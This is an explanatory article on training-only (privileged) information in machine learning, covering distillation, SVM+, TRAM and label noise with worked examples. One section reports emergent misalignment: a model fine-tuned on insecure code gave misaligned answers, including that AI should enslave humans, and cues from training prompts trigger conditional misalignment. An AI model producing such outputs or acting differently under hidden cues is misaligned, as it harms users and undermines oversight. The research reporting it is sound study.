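# Training-only information and what a model learns to condition on

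## Training-only information and what it means to condition on something

Training-only information is any signal that developers have while they train a machine-learning model but that the model lacks in use. The older literature, beginning with Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist in 2009, calls it privileged information. Such signals are common because the people who assemble a dataset usually know where each item came from and who labelled it, and may also have expert notes or a worked answer. This information can change what the model learns from the rest of its training data, and researchers have used it deliberately for that purpose, first to counter mislabelled data and more recently to counter misbehavior in language models.

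Suppose a company pays two people to label photographs as cats or dogs so that it can train a classifier. One looks at each photograph, and the other flips a coin. The company records who supplied each label, but the photographs that customers upload later have no annotator. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) starts from an annotator who labels at random, like the second person. If the model receives the annotator's identity as an input during training, it can attribute the random labels to that person. Without that input, the random labels look like real ambiguity in the photographs.

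Here *x* is the input that the model has both in training and in use (the photograph), *a* is the training-only signal (the annotator's identity) and *y* is the target (the label). The training data are triplets (*x*, *a*, *y*), but in use the model receives only *x*. In an example from *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015), *x* is the image of a biopsy, *a* is an oncologist's report on that image and *y* is whether the tissue is cancerous. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from online retail in which *a* is clicks. A click is a strong sign that a purchase will follow, but the shop has to make its prediction before the customer has clicked on anything.

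Suppose the coin-flipper labels a random 30% of the photographs, and that for one blurry picture the careful annotator would write "cat" nine times in ten. A model that takes *a* as an input can learn both annotators' probabilities of writing "cat", 0.9 for the careful one and 0.5 for the other. From the photograph alone, the chance that the label reads "cat" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Both 0.78 and 0.9 are correct, the first as a forecast of the next label from this pair of annotators and the second as a forecast of what a careful person would write. Provodin and colleagues object on these grounds to the claim that annotator data "explain away" label noise, meaning that one available cause accounts for the odd labels, so they are attributed less to other causes. They reran a synthetic test in which 30% of the labels were random, and found that training with the annotator's identity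 ended at the average over both kinds of label, well short of the noise-free curve.

### Correlating, representing, depending

A model conditions on a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's outputs. Showing this requires an experiment. People often accept weaker evidence instead, such as a correlation between the feature and the output, or a finding that the model carries information about the feature.

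*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of a price that correlates with a protected characteristic without depending on it. An insurer knows two permitted facts about each customer, X₁ and X₂, which are independent of each other. The law bars it from using a protected characteristic, D, which has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. Expected claims equal X₁, so the accurate price is X₁. That price correlates with D, but changing D while holding X₁ fixed would not change the price. X₁ and X₂ together account for 82% of D's variance (0.1² + 0.9²), but the price does not depend on this information about D. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) builds the distinction between correlation and influence into its definition of a proxy, which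 requires a model component to correlate closely with the protected attribute and also influence the output.

Researchers usually look for information in a neural network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers pass along). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the objects' activations for others changed the model's answer, even though probes found little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the objects' activations, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that disturbing certain features in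 a language model changed a probe's output but not the model's behavior. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) therefore argues that the proper test of whether a model uses information is intervention, however accurately a probe can decode it.

Training-only information adds a complication because the signal is absent after training, so nobody can vary it. A model that takes only photographs can condition on the annotator only indirectly, through features of the photographs that correlated with the annotator. If the coin-flipper had annotated all the night-time pictures, darkness would carry information about *a*, and access to *a* during training could change how much the finished model's answers depend on darkness. In language models, *a* is often text, so a user can type it, or something like it, into the finished model's input.

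### Where the signal enters

One place is the targets. Developers first train a teacher, a model that sees *a*, and then train a student that sees only *x* to match the teacher's outputs. This is distillation, and the targets are usually the teacher's full probabilities over the possible answers. The student never receives *a*, but the numbers it learns to match depend on *a*. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p:

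D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

with the sum running over the possible labels. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as q gives low probability to outcomes that p makes likely. Collier and colleagues prove that, of all predictors that see only *x*, the one with the smallest expected KL divergence from the probabilities given both *x* and *a* is the plain average, p(y|x). For the blurry photograph that means answering 0.78. The expected divergence is then about 0.09 (with natural logarithms), whereas a student that answers 0.9 incurs about 0.15.

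Developers can also put *a* into the input next to *x*, but they must later decide what to put in its place. In a language model, the signal can be in the system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The developer can train with one system prompt and serve the model with another, or with none. Inoculation prompting does this by using a training prompt that asks for an unwanted behavior, so that the model will not show it once the request is removed. Removing text is less well defined than setting a number to zero. A network trained only with the prompt has seen no examples without it, so its behavior without the prompt depends on how it generalizes.

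The signal can also determine which weights training changes. For each weight, a gradient gives the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased slightly, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. TRAM, the method of Collier and colleagues, has a shared component that turns *x* into features and two output heads on top of it. The first head receives the features and *a*, while the second receives only the features and is the one used to serve users. Only gradients from the first head update the shared component. This is meant to let the first head use *a* to fit the coin-flipper's labels, so that those labels affect the features less.

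### A linear example

The consequences are easiest to follow in a model small enough to solve by hand. Let

y = wx + va, with a = rx + u

where *x* has mean zero and variance 1, *u* is mean-zero noise independent of *x*, and w = 1, v = 2, r = 0.5. One unit of *x* adds 1 to *y* directly, one unit of *a* adds 2, and *a* tends to be half of *x*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

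y = x + 2(0.5x + u) = 2x + 2u.

A regression of *y* on *x* alone therefore gives a slope of 2. Half of that slope comes from *a*, because *x* is a partial proxy for it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and its size is v × r = 1.

Distillation does not remove it. The teacher takes both variables as input and learns *x* + 2*a* exactly. The student takes only *x*, and for a given *x* the teacher's outputs average *x* + 2(0.5*x*) = 2*x*, so with unlimited data the student's slope is 2 as well. Under ordinary least squares, the slopes with and without distillation are equal even in a small sample, provided the student trains on the teacher's own examples. The teacher's residuals are uncorrelated with *x* in that sample, so removing them from the targets does not change the slope.

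If we now fit *y* on *x* and *a* together, keep the fitted weights of 1 and 2, and set *a* to 0 when using the model, the prediction is *x*, a slope of 1. The data are unchanged, and the joint fit is the one the distillation teacher used.

This last procedure needs *a* to vary independently of *x*. Without the noise *u*, *a* would be exactly 0.5x, every pair of weights with w + 0.5v = 2 would fit equally well, and zeroing *a* could leave any slope. The procedure would also fail if *a* were a copy of *y*, because the fit would put all its weight on *a*, and zeroing *a* would leave a model that had learned nothing about *x*. Neural networks can fail in a similar way. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) supplied the training label itself as *a* and found that most methods then did worse than a model trained without *a*.

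The slopes of 2 and 1 come from two different operations on the same fitted function f(x, a) = x + 2a. Distillation averages f over the values of *a* that actually accompany a given *x*:

∫ f(x, a) p(a|x) da = 2x.

Zeroing *a* holds it fixed whatever *x* is. In this example that gives the same result as averaging over some distribution p\* that ignores *x* and has mean zero:

∫ f(x, a) p\*(a) da = x.

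The equivalence holds only when the model is linear and the signal has mean zero. It fails for the blurry photograph, where averaging over the annotators in their usual proportions gives 0.78 and fixing the annotator as the careful one gives 0.9.

Insurance researchers use both integrals under other names. European law forbids insurers from setting prices by gender, and Lindholm and colleagues point out that deleting the gender column is not enough, because other columns can stand in for it. Deleting the column gives a price averaged over p(a|x). Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, contrast this with a "discrimination-free price" that averages over a fixed distribution of the protected attribute, the same for every customer. Computing that price requires the attribute during training, even though no customer's price may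 depend on it. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had already proposed a way to eliminate proxy effects while losing less accuracy than a ban on every variable that correlates with a forbidden one.

Which slope predicts better depends on whether the link between *a* and *x* still holds when the model is used. If a = r′x + noise in use, with everything else as before, the best slope is 1 + 2r′. Any other slope raises the squared error by the square of its distance from that value.

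| Link in use (r′) | Best slope | Added error with slope 2 | Added error with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in training | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

While the link holds, *x* is a legitimate clue to *a*, which affects *y* whether or not anyone records it, so ignoring the clue reduces accuracy. Once the link falls below half its original strength, the slope of 1 does better, but when the link reverses, as in the last row, both slopes are wrong. Lindholm and colleagues note that the correlations in their example could likewise be positive in one company's portfolio and negative in another's. A regulator who objects to *x* standing in for gender will want the slope of 1 even where the link is stable and that slope is less accurate.

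### Emergent misalignment

The same issue arises in a less tidy form with language models, most often during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The training is on-policy if the model itself produced the examples, and off-policy if they came from people or another model. The developer wants the model to learn what the examples demonstrate, but it is hard to predict how widely the model will apply what it learns.

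The best-known surprise of this sort is emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that follows from fine-tuning on narrow bad behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as trained. On a set of questions that had nothing to do with code, about one in five of its answers was misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. In reply to a question about its philosophical views, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

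Other groups have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o, first with code and then with incorrect advice, where subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it compared, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where misalignment on a deception benchmark rose by 23.1 percentage points, but it cites other work that found no effect from insecure code in the smaller Qwen3-32B.

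In one of the original control experiments, Betley's team fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither this dataset nor one of secure code produced the broad misbehavior. The educational answers were still insecure, but the training prompts gave an innocent reason for them that the test questions did not mention. Like *a* in the linear example, the stated purpose accounted for part of the target in training and was missing later. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) returned to the educational data with a newer model, GPT-4.1. When they put cues from the training prompts into the test questions, the misaligned answers appeared, a pattern they call conditional misalignment.

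## Distillation from a teacher that sees more than the student

The idea of a teacher with extra information is older than distillation. Vapnik raised it in 2006 as "learning using hidden information", and Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed it under its present name, learning using privileged information. The training data are again triplets (*x*, *a*, *y*), but the task is the same as in ordinary learning, which is to find the rule with the smallest probability of error within a fixed set of rules that take only *x*. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, adapts an example from their paper in which *x* is a patient's current symptoms, *a* is how those symptoms develop over three months, and *y* is the outcome of the treatment after a year. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, motivate the approach by observing that people need far fewer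 examples than machines do, and that human teachers supply explanations as well as right answers.

### Knowing which examples are hard

The original method extends the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a flat boundary w·x + b = 0 and leaves the widest possible margin around it. When no such boundary separates all the training examples, the SVM gives each example *i* a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0 and minimizes

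‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ,

where the constant C sets the price of slack. An example well inside its own side needs no slack. One inside the margin needs up to 1, and one on the wrong side of the boundary needs more than 1.

Slack matters because unavoidable errors slow learning down. If some rule in the set makes no errors, the learner can discard any rule that makes a mistake. A rule that errs on 1% of cases has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 training examples without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007), so bad rules drop out quickly, and the error of those that remain falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If every rule sometimes errs, the learner can't discard a rule for a single mistake. It has to compare error rates, which it can estimate from n examples only to within about 1/√n. According to Vapnik and Izmailov, bounds of the same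 order require 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

Now imagine a teacher who could supply, for every training example, the slack that the best rule in the set would need. A mistake that the best rule also makes would no longer count against a candidate, while any violation beyond the supplied slack would eliminate it. Vapnik and Izmailov show that, with probability 1 − η, the error of the learned rule is then at most

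error of the best rule + O((h − ln η)/n),

up to logarithmic factors. Here h is the VC dimension of the set, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. The result assumes that h is finite, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the slacks are exactly those of the best rule.

No real teacher knows these slack values, so SVM+ estimates them from the privileged information as ξᵢ = w′·aᵢ + b′. It fits the boundary and the slack function together by minimizing ½(‖w‖² + γ‖w′‖²) + C Σ ξᵢ, where γ limits the size of w′. If there are 1,000 examples and the privileged information for each is five numbers, SVM+ fits six parameters for the slack function instead of 1,000 separate slacks. A pathologist's remark that some cells are "of unclear origin" could help estimate the slack for an image, because it marks the image as hard to classify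 even though it doesn't give the class.

The faster rate also requires learning the slack function quickly, and in standard situations it is learned only at the rate 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov say that a well-chosen signal can speed this up, and they guess that a good teacher can find one. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives conditions on the signal under which a related method does learn much faster. *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) calls the main condition strong because the privileged features alone must be enough to express the best classifier.

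Vapnik and Izmailov also assume that all the information in *a* originates in *x*, so no rule based on *a* can beat the best rule based on *x*. This assumption fits when *a* comes from a pathologist who looks at the same image as the classifier. It does not fit another of their examples, in which *x* is what doctors know before an operation and *a* includes complications during it. Complications provide information about the outcome that cannot be fully predicted from *x*.

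### Generalized distillation

Distillation began as a way to make large models cheaper to run. As Lopez-Paz and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed it in 2015 because the most accurate systems were often ensembles of large networks, too expensive for everyday use. In their version, a large teacher and a small student receive the same input. Lopez-Paz and colleagues gave the teacher a different one. Their generalized distillation has three steps:

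1. Train a teacher fₜ to predict *y* from *a*.
2. Compute the teacher's soft labels, sᵢ = σ(fₜ(aᵢ)/T). The function σ, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities, and T > 0 is the temperature.
3. Train a student fₛ, which takes only *x*, to minimize the average over the examples of (1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(fₛ(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(fₛ(xᵢ))).

The loss ℓ(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) is the cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant when the targets are fixed. The imitation parameter λ runs from 0, where the student trains only on the original labels, to 1, where it trains only on the teacher's soft labels. Raising the temperature T flattens the soft labels. If the teacher gives two classes scores of 4 and 0, its probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 4.

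In Hinton's version, *a* equals *x* and the student is simpler than the teacher. In Vapnik's, *a* differs from *x* and the student is more complex than the teacher, because a rule that takes pixels as input has to be richer than one that takes a pathologist's report. Later systems need not fit either description. In the video tracker of *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (2026), teacher and student have the same architecture and size, but two of the teacher's four reference images of the target come from the current and future frames.

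Lopez-Paz and colleagues use assumed learning rates to argue that a teacher can help a student learn faster. A student working alone approaches the best rule at the rate 1/√n. A simple teacher with a good signal approaches it at 1/n, and the student then approaches the teacher at 1/n^α, with α between ½ and 1. If α is above ½ and the teacher's own limitations are small, the student learns faster with the teacher than alone. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe that α is usually above ½, because a probability carries more information than a label, but they do not prove it. Provodin and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to satisfy in general.

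In their synthetic tests, Lopez-Paz and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Each *x* consisted of 50 random numbers. They trained on 200 examples, tested on 10,000, and repeated each experiment 100 times with λ = T = 1.

| What *a* contains | Teacher, given *a* | Student trained on labels only | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary (the labels are noisy) | 96% | 88% | 95% |
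| The 3 inputs that determine the label, the same 3 in every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| A noise-free copy of *x* | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The 3 inputs that determine the label, a different 3 in each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The teacher's soft labels explain both large gains. In the top row, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues call "clean labels", the ordinary student has to estimate 50 weights from 200 yes-or-no answers, some of them wrong. The soft labels vary smoothly with the distance and contain none of the noise in individual labels, so they give the distilled student 200 almost exact equations for the same 50 weights. In the second row, the teacher has only three weights to learn. Its soft labels do not depend on the other 47 inputs, so the student learns to ignore them. The signal has changed which features the finished model relies on, even though that model never receives it.

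The other two designs brought no significant gain. Where *a* was a noise-free copy, even a student that knew the true boundary would classify only 75% of the noisy inputs correctly, so it could not close most of the gap with the teacher. Lopez-Paz and colleagues add that the clean copy is independent of the noise and so cannot help the student deal with it. In the last row, *x* does not indicate which three inputs matter in a given example, and the best possible rule based on *x* would be right less than 60% of the time. They liken this design to drawing a box around the object of interest in each photograph. That comparison understates what a student could learn from photographs, since the picture itself usually shows where the object is.

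### More data and longer training

Provodin and colleagues reran the two successful designs with larger training sets. In the clean-label design, ordinary training reached 87% accuracy with 200 examples, 92% with 500, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. The distilled student scored 95% throughout, so it had no advantage at 2,000. In the design that marked the relevant inputs, the distilled student's lead shrank from 12 points at 200 examples to one point at 2,000, and disappeared at 5,000.

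Provodin and colleagues also traced two of the original results on less artificial data to other causes. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had trained a teacher on full-size images of handwritten digits and a student on versions shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, and had reported a clear gain with 300 or 500 images. They had stopped training after 50 passes through the data, and the gain vanished when Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer. In a robot-arm task, the original code divided the teacher's finished outputs by the temperature, which pushed the student's targets toward zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with a constant zero, the resulting student performed better than all the others.

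Their own tests used four real datasets and averaged ten runs on each. The scores for purchases and heart disease use a ranking measure on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The other two scores are accuracies.

| Dataset | Trained without *a* | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
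| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The signal helped the teacher in every case but never the student. The datasets are large, with roughly 90,000 records for the asteroids and 900,000 for smoking and drinking, so the experiments test distillation where a shortage of labels matters least. Provodin and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a benefit elsewhere.

### Why the target stays the same

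In the linear example, distillation left the student's slope unchanged. The same reasoning holds more generally, and it explains why the advantage fades as data accumulate:

1. The finished student receives only *x*, so it must give the same output in all cases that share the same *x*.
2. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best single output for those cases is the average of their targets. With the original labels as targets, that average is E[y|x], the expected value of *y* given *x*.
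3. A teacher that has learned correctly from *x* and *a* together outputs E[y|x, a]. The average of this over the values of *a* that accompany a given *x* is again E[y|x].
4. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible student and successful training, the student reaches the average of its targets.

So the student ends at E[y|x] with or without the teacher, and for any λ. The teacher's signal can still change the path of training and, with limited data, the variance, meaning how much the result depends on the particular sample. If one of the premises fails, the signal can also introduce a bias, a systematic error that more data will not remove.

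The argument still holds if the only change is that the student has a less flexible form. Both losses depend on the targets only through their average at each *x*, so the best student of any given form is the same for either set of targets. Premise 3, however, fails if the temperature is not 1, and usually also if the teacher sees only *a*, as in generalized distillation. In the linear example, if *u* has variance 0.75, a teacher that sees only *a* learns 2.5*a*, and its student has a slope of 1.25 instead of 2.

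*PAST* (2026) uses a constructed example to show that a teacher can always succeed without helping the student. The task is to write a string of identical bits. For a ten-bit string, a student that writes random bits succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher is given the last bit of a string the student wrote and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. But at every position, the student's earlier bits give no information about that last bit, so the teacher's advice averages out to 50–50. Distillation changes nothing because the student already chooses its bits with those odds.

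*Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2022) gives a case in which training-only information provably reduces variance. The task is to predict an outcome from early measurements, such as a patient's first test results, when the training data also include measurements taken between those and the outcome. The method estimates each step from one measurement to the next and multiplies the estimates together. If every step is linear with Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions, and each measurement depends only on the one before, the method is unbiased and its average error is never larger than that of a direct regression. The proof requires the steps to be linear. For example, if the middle measurement is the square of the first and the outcome is the square root of the middle one, with all values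 positive, the outcome equals the first measurement apart from noise. A direct linear regression is then correct, but the chain of two linear fits is biased.

### When the teacher knows too much

Yang and colleagues studied search ranking, where few examples have positive labels and many have no useful label. Their teacher sees both *x* and *a* and labels those remaining examples for the student. On three public datasets, distillation raised the quality score of the top eight results by 9.5%, 3.7% and 4.5% compared with training without a teacher. A teacher without privileged features raised it by at most 1%, so the privileged features accounted for most of the gain. A teacher that saw only *a* raised the score by 7.7% on one dataset and lowered it by 5.4% and 15% on the others. They selected the best version of each model by its score on the test data, which makes all the results look better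 than they are.

Their analysis of a linear model explains where such gains come from. Let *y* be x·w + a·v plus noise of variance σ², with *a* independent of *x*. To a student trained on the labels, the part of *y* that comes from *a* is just more noise. With d ordinary features and n labelled examples, the squared error of its weights is of order d(σ² + ‖v‖²)/n. If there are also m unlabelled pairs (*x*, *a*), the teacher can predict *y* for all of them, and the student's error is of order

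dσ²/n + d‖v‖²/(n + m).

The variation due to *a* now averages out over n + m examples instead of n. With m = 0 there is no gain. Provodin and colleagues derive a slight loss for that case, but it comes from terms they dropped as negligible. Under least squares the two students are identical, as in the linear example.

Unlabelled data may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two groups, since Provodin and colleagues had a label for every training example. An image experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues is also consistent with this explanation. Distillation did not help when it used only 300 labelled images, but it helped significantly once the teacher had also labelled the rest of a 50,000-image training set.

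A more predictive privileged feature does not always produce a better student. Yang and colleagues made an artificial privileged feature increasingly similar to the label, until it was an exact copy. The student's ranking performance improved at first and then got worse. A teacher that has nearly the whole label as an input also reproduces the label's random errors and passes them on to the student. On Amazon data, the best teacher used information about which products customers had added to their carts. It scored 2.29 times the baseline, compared with 2.12 times for the teacher that used clicks. But the click teacher's student did slightly better, scoring 8.2% above the baseline, compared with 7.3% for the cart teacher's student.

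The same pattern appears in their linear model if *a* reveals only some of the hidden factors behind *y*. Let V be the variance that all the hidden factors contribute, and Vₐ the part due to the k factors that *a* reveals. Apart from a small remainder, the expected squared error of the student's weights is

d(σ² + V − Vₐ)/(n − d − k − 1) + dVₐ/(n + m − d − 1).

Each added factor raises Vₐ, which lowers the first term. But it also gives the teacher one more weight to estimate from the same labels, which raises k and shrinks the denominator. A simulation by Yang and colleagues uses ten hidden factors with weights 10, 9, …, 1 and σ = 15. With those values, 10 ordinary features, 30 labelled examples and unlimited unlabelled ones, the error is about 321 with no privileged features, 196 with the six strongest and 250 with all ten.

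### Training teacher and student together

Weak signals cause a related problem, since a teacher with few labels may fit noise in *a* and pass its mistakes on through thousands of invented labels. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Shi, Hagrass and Klusowski (2026), in *Coupled Training with Privileged Information and Unlabeled Data*, proposed to train both models at once. The student f and the teacher g together minimize

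Σ (y − f(x))² + Σ′ (g(x, a) − f(x))² + κ Σ (y − g(x, a))²,

where Σ runs over the labelled examples and Σ′ over the unlabelled ones. The middle term pulls the two models toward each other, so the student can correct the teacher. The constant κ controls how closely the teacher must fit the labels. As κ approaches zero, the teacher simply copies the student, and the method reduces to training on labels alone. A very large κ gives the usual procedure, in which the teacher is finished before the student starts.

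In line with the general argument, Shi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and function classes that contain the right answers, the student converges to E[y|x] for every positive κ. The teacher converges to a mixture of E[y|x] and E[y|x, a], with weight nκ/(m + nκ) on the latter. With n = 200 labelled examples, m = 10,000 unlabelled ones and κ = 50, the two terms have equal weight.

They chose κ by cross-validation, which scores each setting on labelled examples held out from training. In their first test, they predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, with the finer acoustic measurements as *a*. The mean squared error was 77.3 with labels alone, 83.3 with a separately trained teacher and 72.6 with coupled training. These figures come from one division of the patients, but coupled training beat both alternatives in six of eight divisions.

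The second test was to predict whether a bank's customers would take up a deposit, with details of the sales call as *a*. Shi and colleagues measured performance with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities. Averaged over 26 splits of the data, coupled training scored 0.0881, labels alone 0.0893, generalized distillation 0.0907 and a separately trained teacher 0.0928. Coupled training beat labels alone in 22 of the splits. The gain is small, but the two ordinary ways of using the teacher, generalized distillation and separate training, did worse than ignoring *a*. SVM+ scored 0.147, which is worse than the score of about 0.100 for a constant forecast of the average take-up rate. Their theory covers only squared error and convex sets of functions, so it does not extend to the random forests in the Parkinson's test or to the bank classification task.

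## Side information that explains away part of the labels

Distillation uses the training-only signal to change the student's targets. Other methods keep the recorded labels and give the signal to part of the network as an extra input, so that the signal can account for some of the labels in place of the ordinary features. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues liken this to explaining away in probability.

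Take the company with two annotators again. The coin-flipper supplies 30% of the labels, and the other annotator is now always right. Suppose a photograph looks like a cat, with a 10% chance that the animal is a dog, but the label is "dog". The probability of that label is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. The probability that the animal is a dog and is labeled "dog" is 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.085. The label therefore raises the chance of a dog from 10% to 0.085/0.22, or 39%. If we learn that the coin-flipper supplied the label, the chance falls back to 10%. Which animal is in the photograph doesn't affect who labels it, but once we know the label, evidence for one explanation of it makes the other less likely.

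### Competition for the same error

Gradient training has a similar effect. Suppose four photographs all show cats, but one is labelled "dog". The label y is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and *x* = 1 for every photograph because each has cat-like features. The model predicts wx + va, where *a* is the side information. Under squared error, each example changes w in proportion to e·x and v in proportion to e·a, where e = y − wx − va is the remaining error. Both updates use the same e, so the part of y that *a* already predicts no longer changes w.

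| Signal *a* during training | Fitted w | Fitted v | Output with *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every photograph | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 for the wrong label, 0 for the others | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| The label itself | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without a useful signal, the wrong label lowers w to 0.5. If a signal marks only the wrong label, v can fit the mistake and w reaches 1. If the signal is the label itself, v fits all four examples and w ends at 0.

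When *x* and *a* predict the label equally well, how much the model relies on each depends on how fast it learns each weight. Suppose the model predicts the label *y* as w*x* + v*a*, with *x* = *y* and *a* = 3*y* in every example and both weights starting at zero. Each training step changes v three times as much as w, so v = 3w throughout. Training stops when w + 3v = 1, which gives w = 0.1. Setting *a* to zero then leaves a tenth of the correct output, even though *x* alone could have predicted the label perfectly.

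### TRAM

TRAM, short for "transfer and marginalize", is the two-headed method of Collier and colleagues. Both heads use features from a shared extractor, but only the signal head also receives *a*, and only the plain head makes predictions for users. Training minimizes the sum of the two heads' losses, and a stop-gradient ensures that only the signal head's loss updates the extractor. Developers could also train the extractor and signal head first, freeze the features and then fit the plain head. On a relabelled version of the ImageNet photo dataset, joint and separate training gave almost the same accuracy, 72.5% and 72.7% respectively.

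The plain head still trains on every wrong label, so its ideal output is still the average p(y|x), or 0.78 for the blurry photograph in the earlier example. This doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, because "cat" is still the more likely answer. Memorization is more harmful, because a large network can learn that one particular picture of a cat has the label "dog", and the features it learns for this may work poorly on new pictures. If the signal head can fit the mistake from *a*, the extractor is less likely to develop such features.

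The size of the network should therefore matter, and Collier and colleagues found that it did. They relabelled ImageNet with 16 trained models and a seventeenth "annotator" that chose labels at random. TRAM raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.5% in a standard network, but only from 62.1% to 62.4% in one with a quarter of the parameters.

TRAM was also tested on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes that records each annotator's identity, reaction time and experience. The test used 82 annotators, half of them chosen for their poor accuracy. TRAM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1%, but distillation without any training-only signal also reached 70.1%. The annotator data did affect the signal head, whose confidence rose steadily with the annotator's reliability.

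### Which signals help

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues varied the signal while keeping the method fixed. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10H, they gave each image a wrong label whenever any annotator had supplied one, which left 35.4% of the labels correct. They trained on these labels and tested on other, correctly labelled images. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain relabelled photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet-PI, where trained models supplied the labels. The table gives percentages, with accuracies averaged over five runs.

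| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels that are correct | 35.4 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| Accuracy of ordinary training | 55.0 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 47.7 |
| TRAM with real annotator data | 64.9 | 80.5 | 59.7 | 53.3 |
| TRAM told whether the label is wrong | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.4 | 53.6 |
| TRAM given the label itself | 38.3 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| TRAM given the annotator's label for wrong examples only | 67.8 | 89.3 | 67.4 | 56.5 |

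The worst and best signals both contain the annotator's label, but the worst includes it for every example and the best only for the mislabeled ones. With the worst signal, the signal head soon fit the whole training set from *a*, and the extractor learned little about the pictures. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that this was "possibly" because the extractor received too little gradient, as in the example where w ended at 0.1. With the best signal, the signal head could fit the mislabeled examples from *a* but still needed the pictures for the rest.

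A signal can protect the features if it makes the labels easier to fit for only the bad examples. If it also does this for the good examples, the features get less training. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to prompts. A signal that shows only that a label is wrong helps less, because the network still has to work out which wrong label the annotator chose, and it may have only the picture to tell the examples apart.

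Real annotator data did not help on the two CIFAR-N datasets, which record annotators' identities and times only as averages over batches of images. The problem was the data, since TRAM did much better on CIFAR-10N when trained with information about which labels were wrong. The gain on CIFAR-10H may come partly from how the labels were chosen. Picking a wrong label wherever one exists probably selects more labels from careless annotators, which would make identity an unusually good predictor of error. When labels were picked at random, 95.1% of them were correct, and TRAM scored 85.1% compared with 85.8% for ordinary training.

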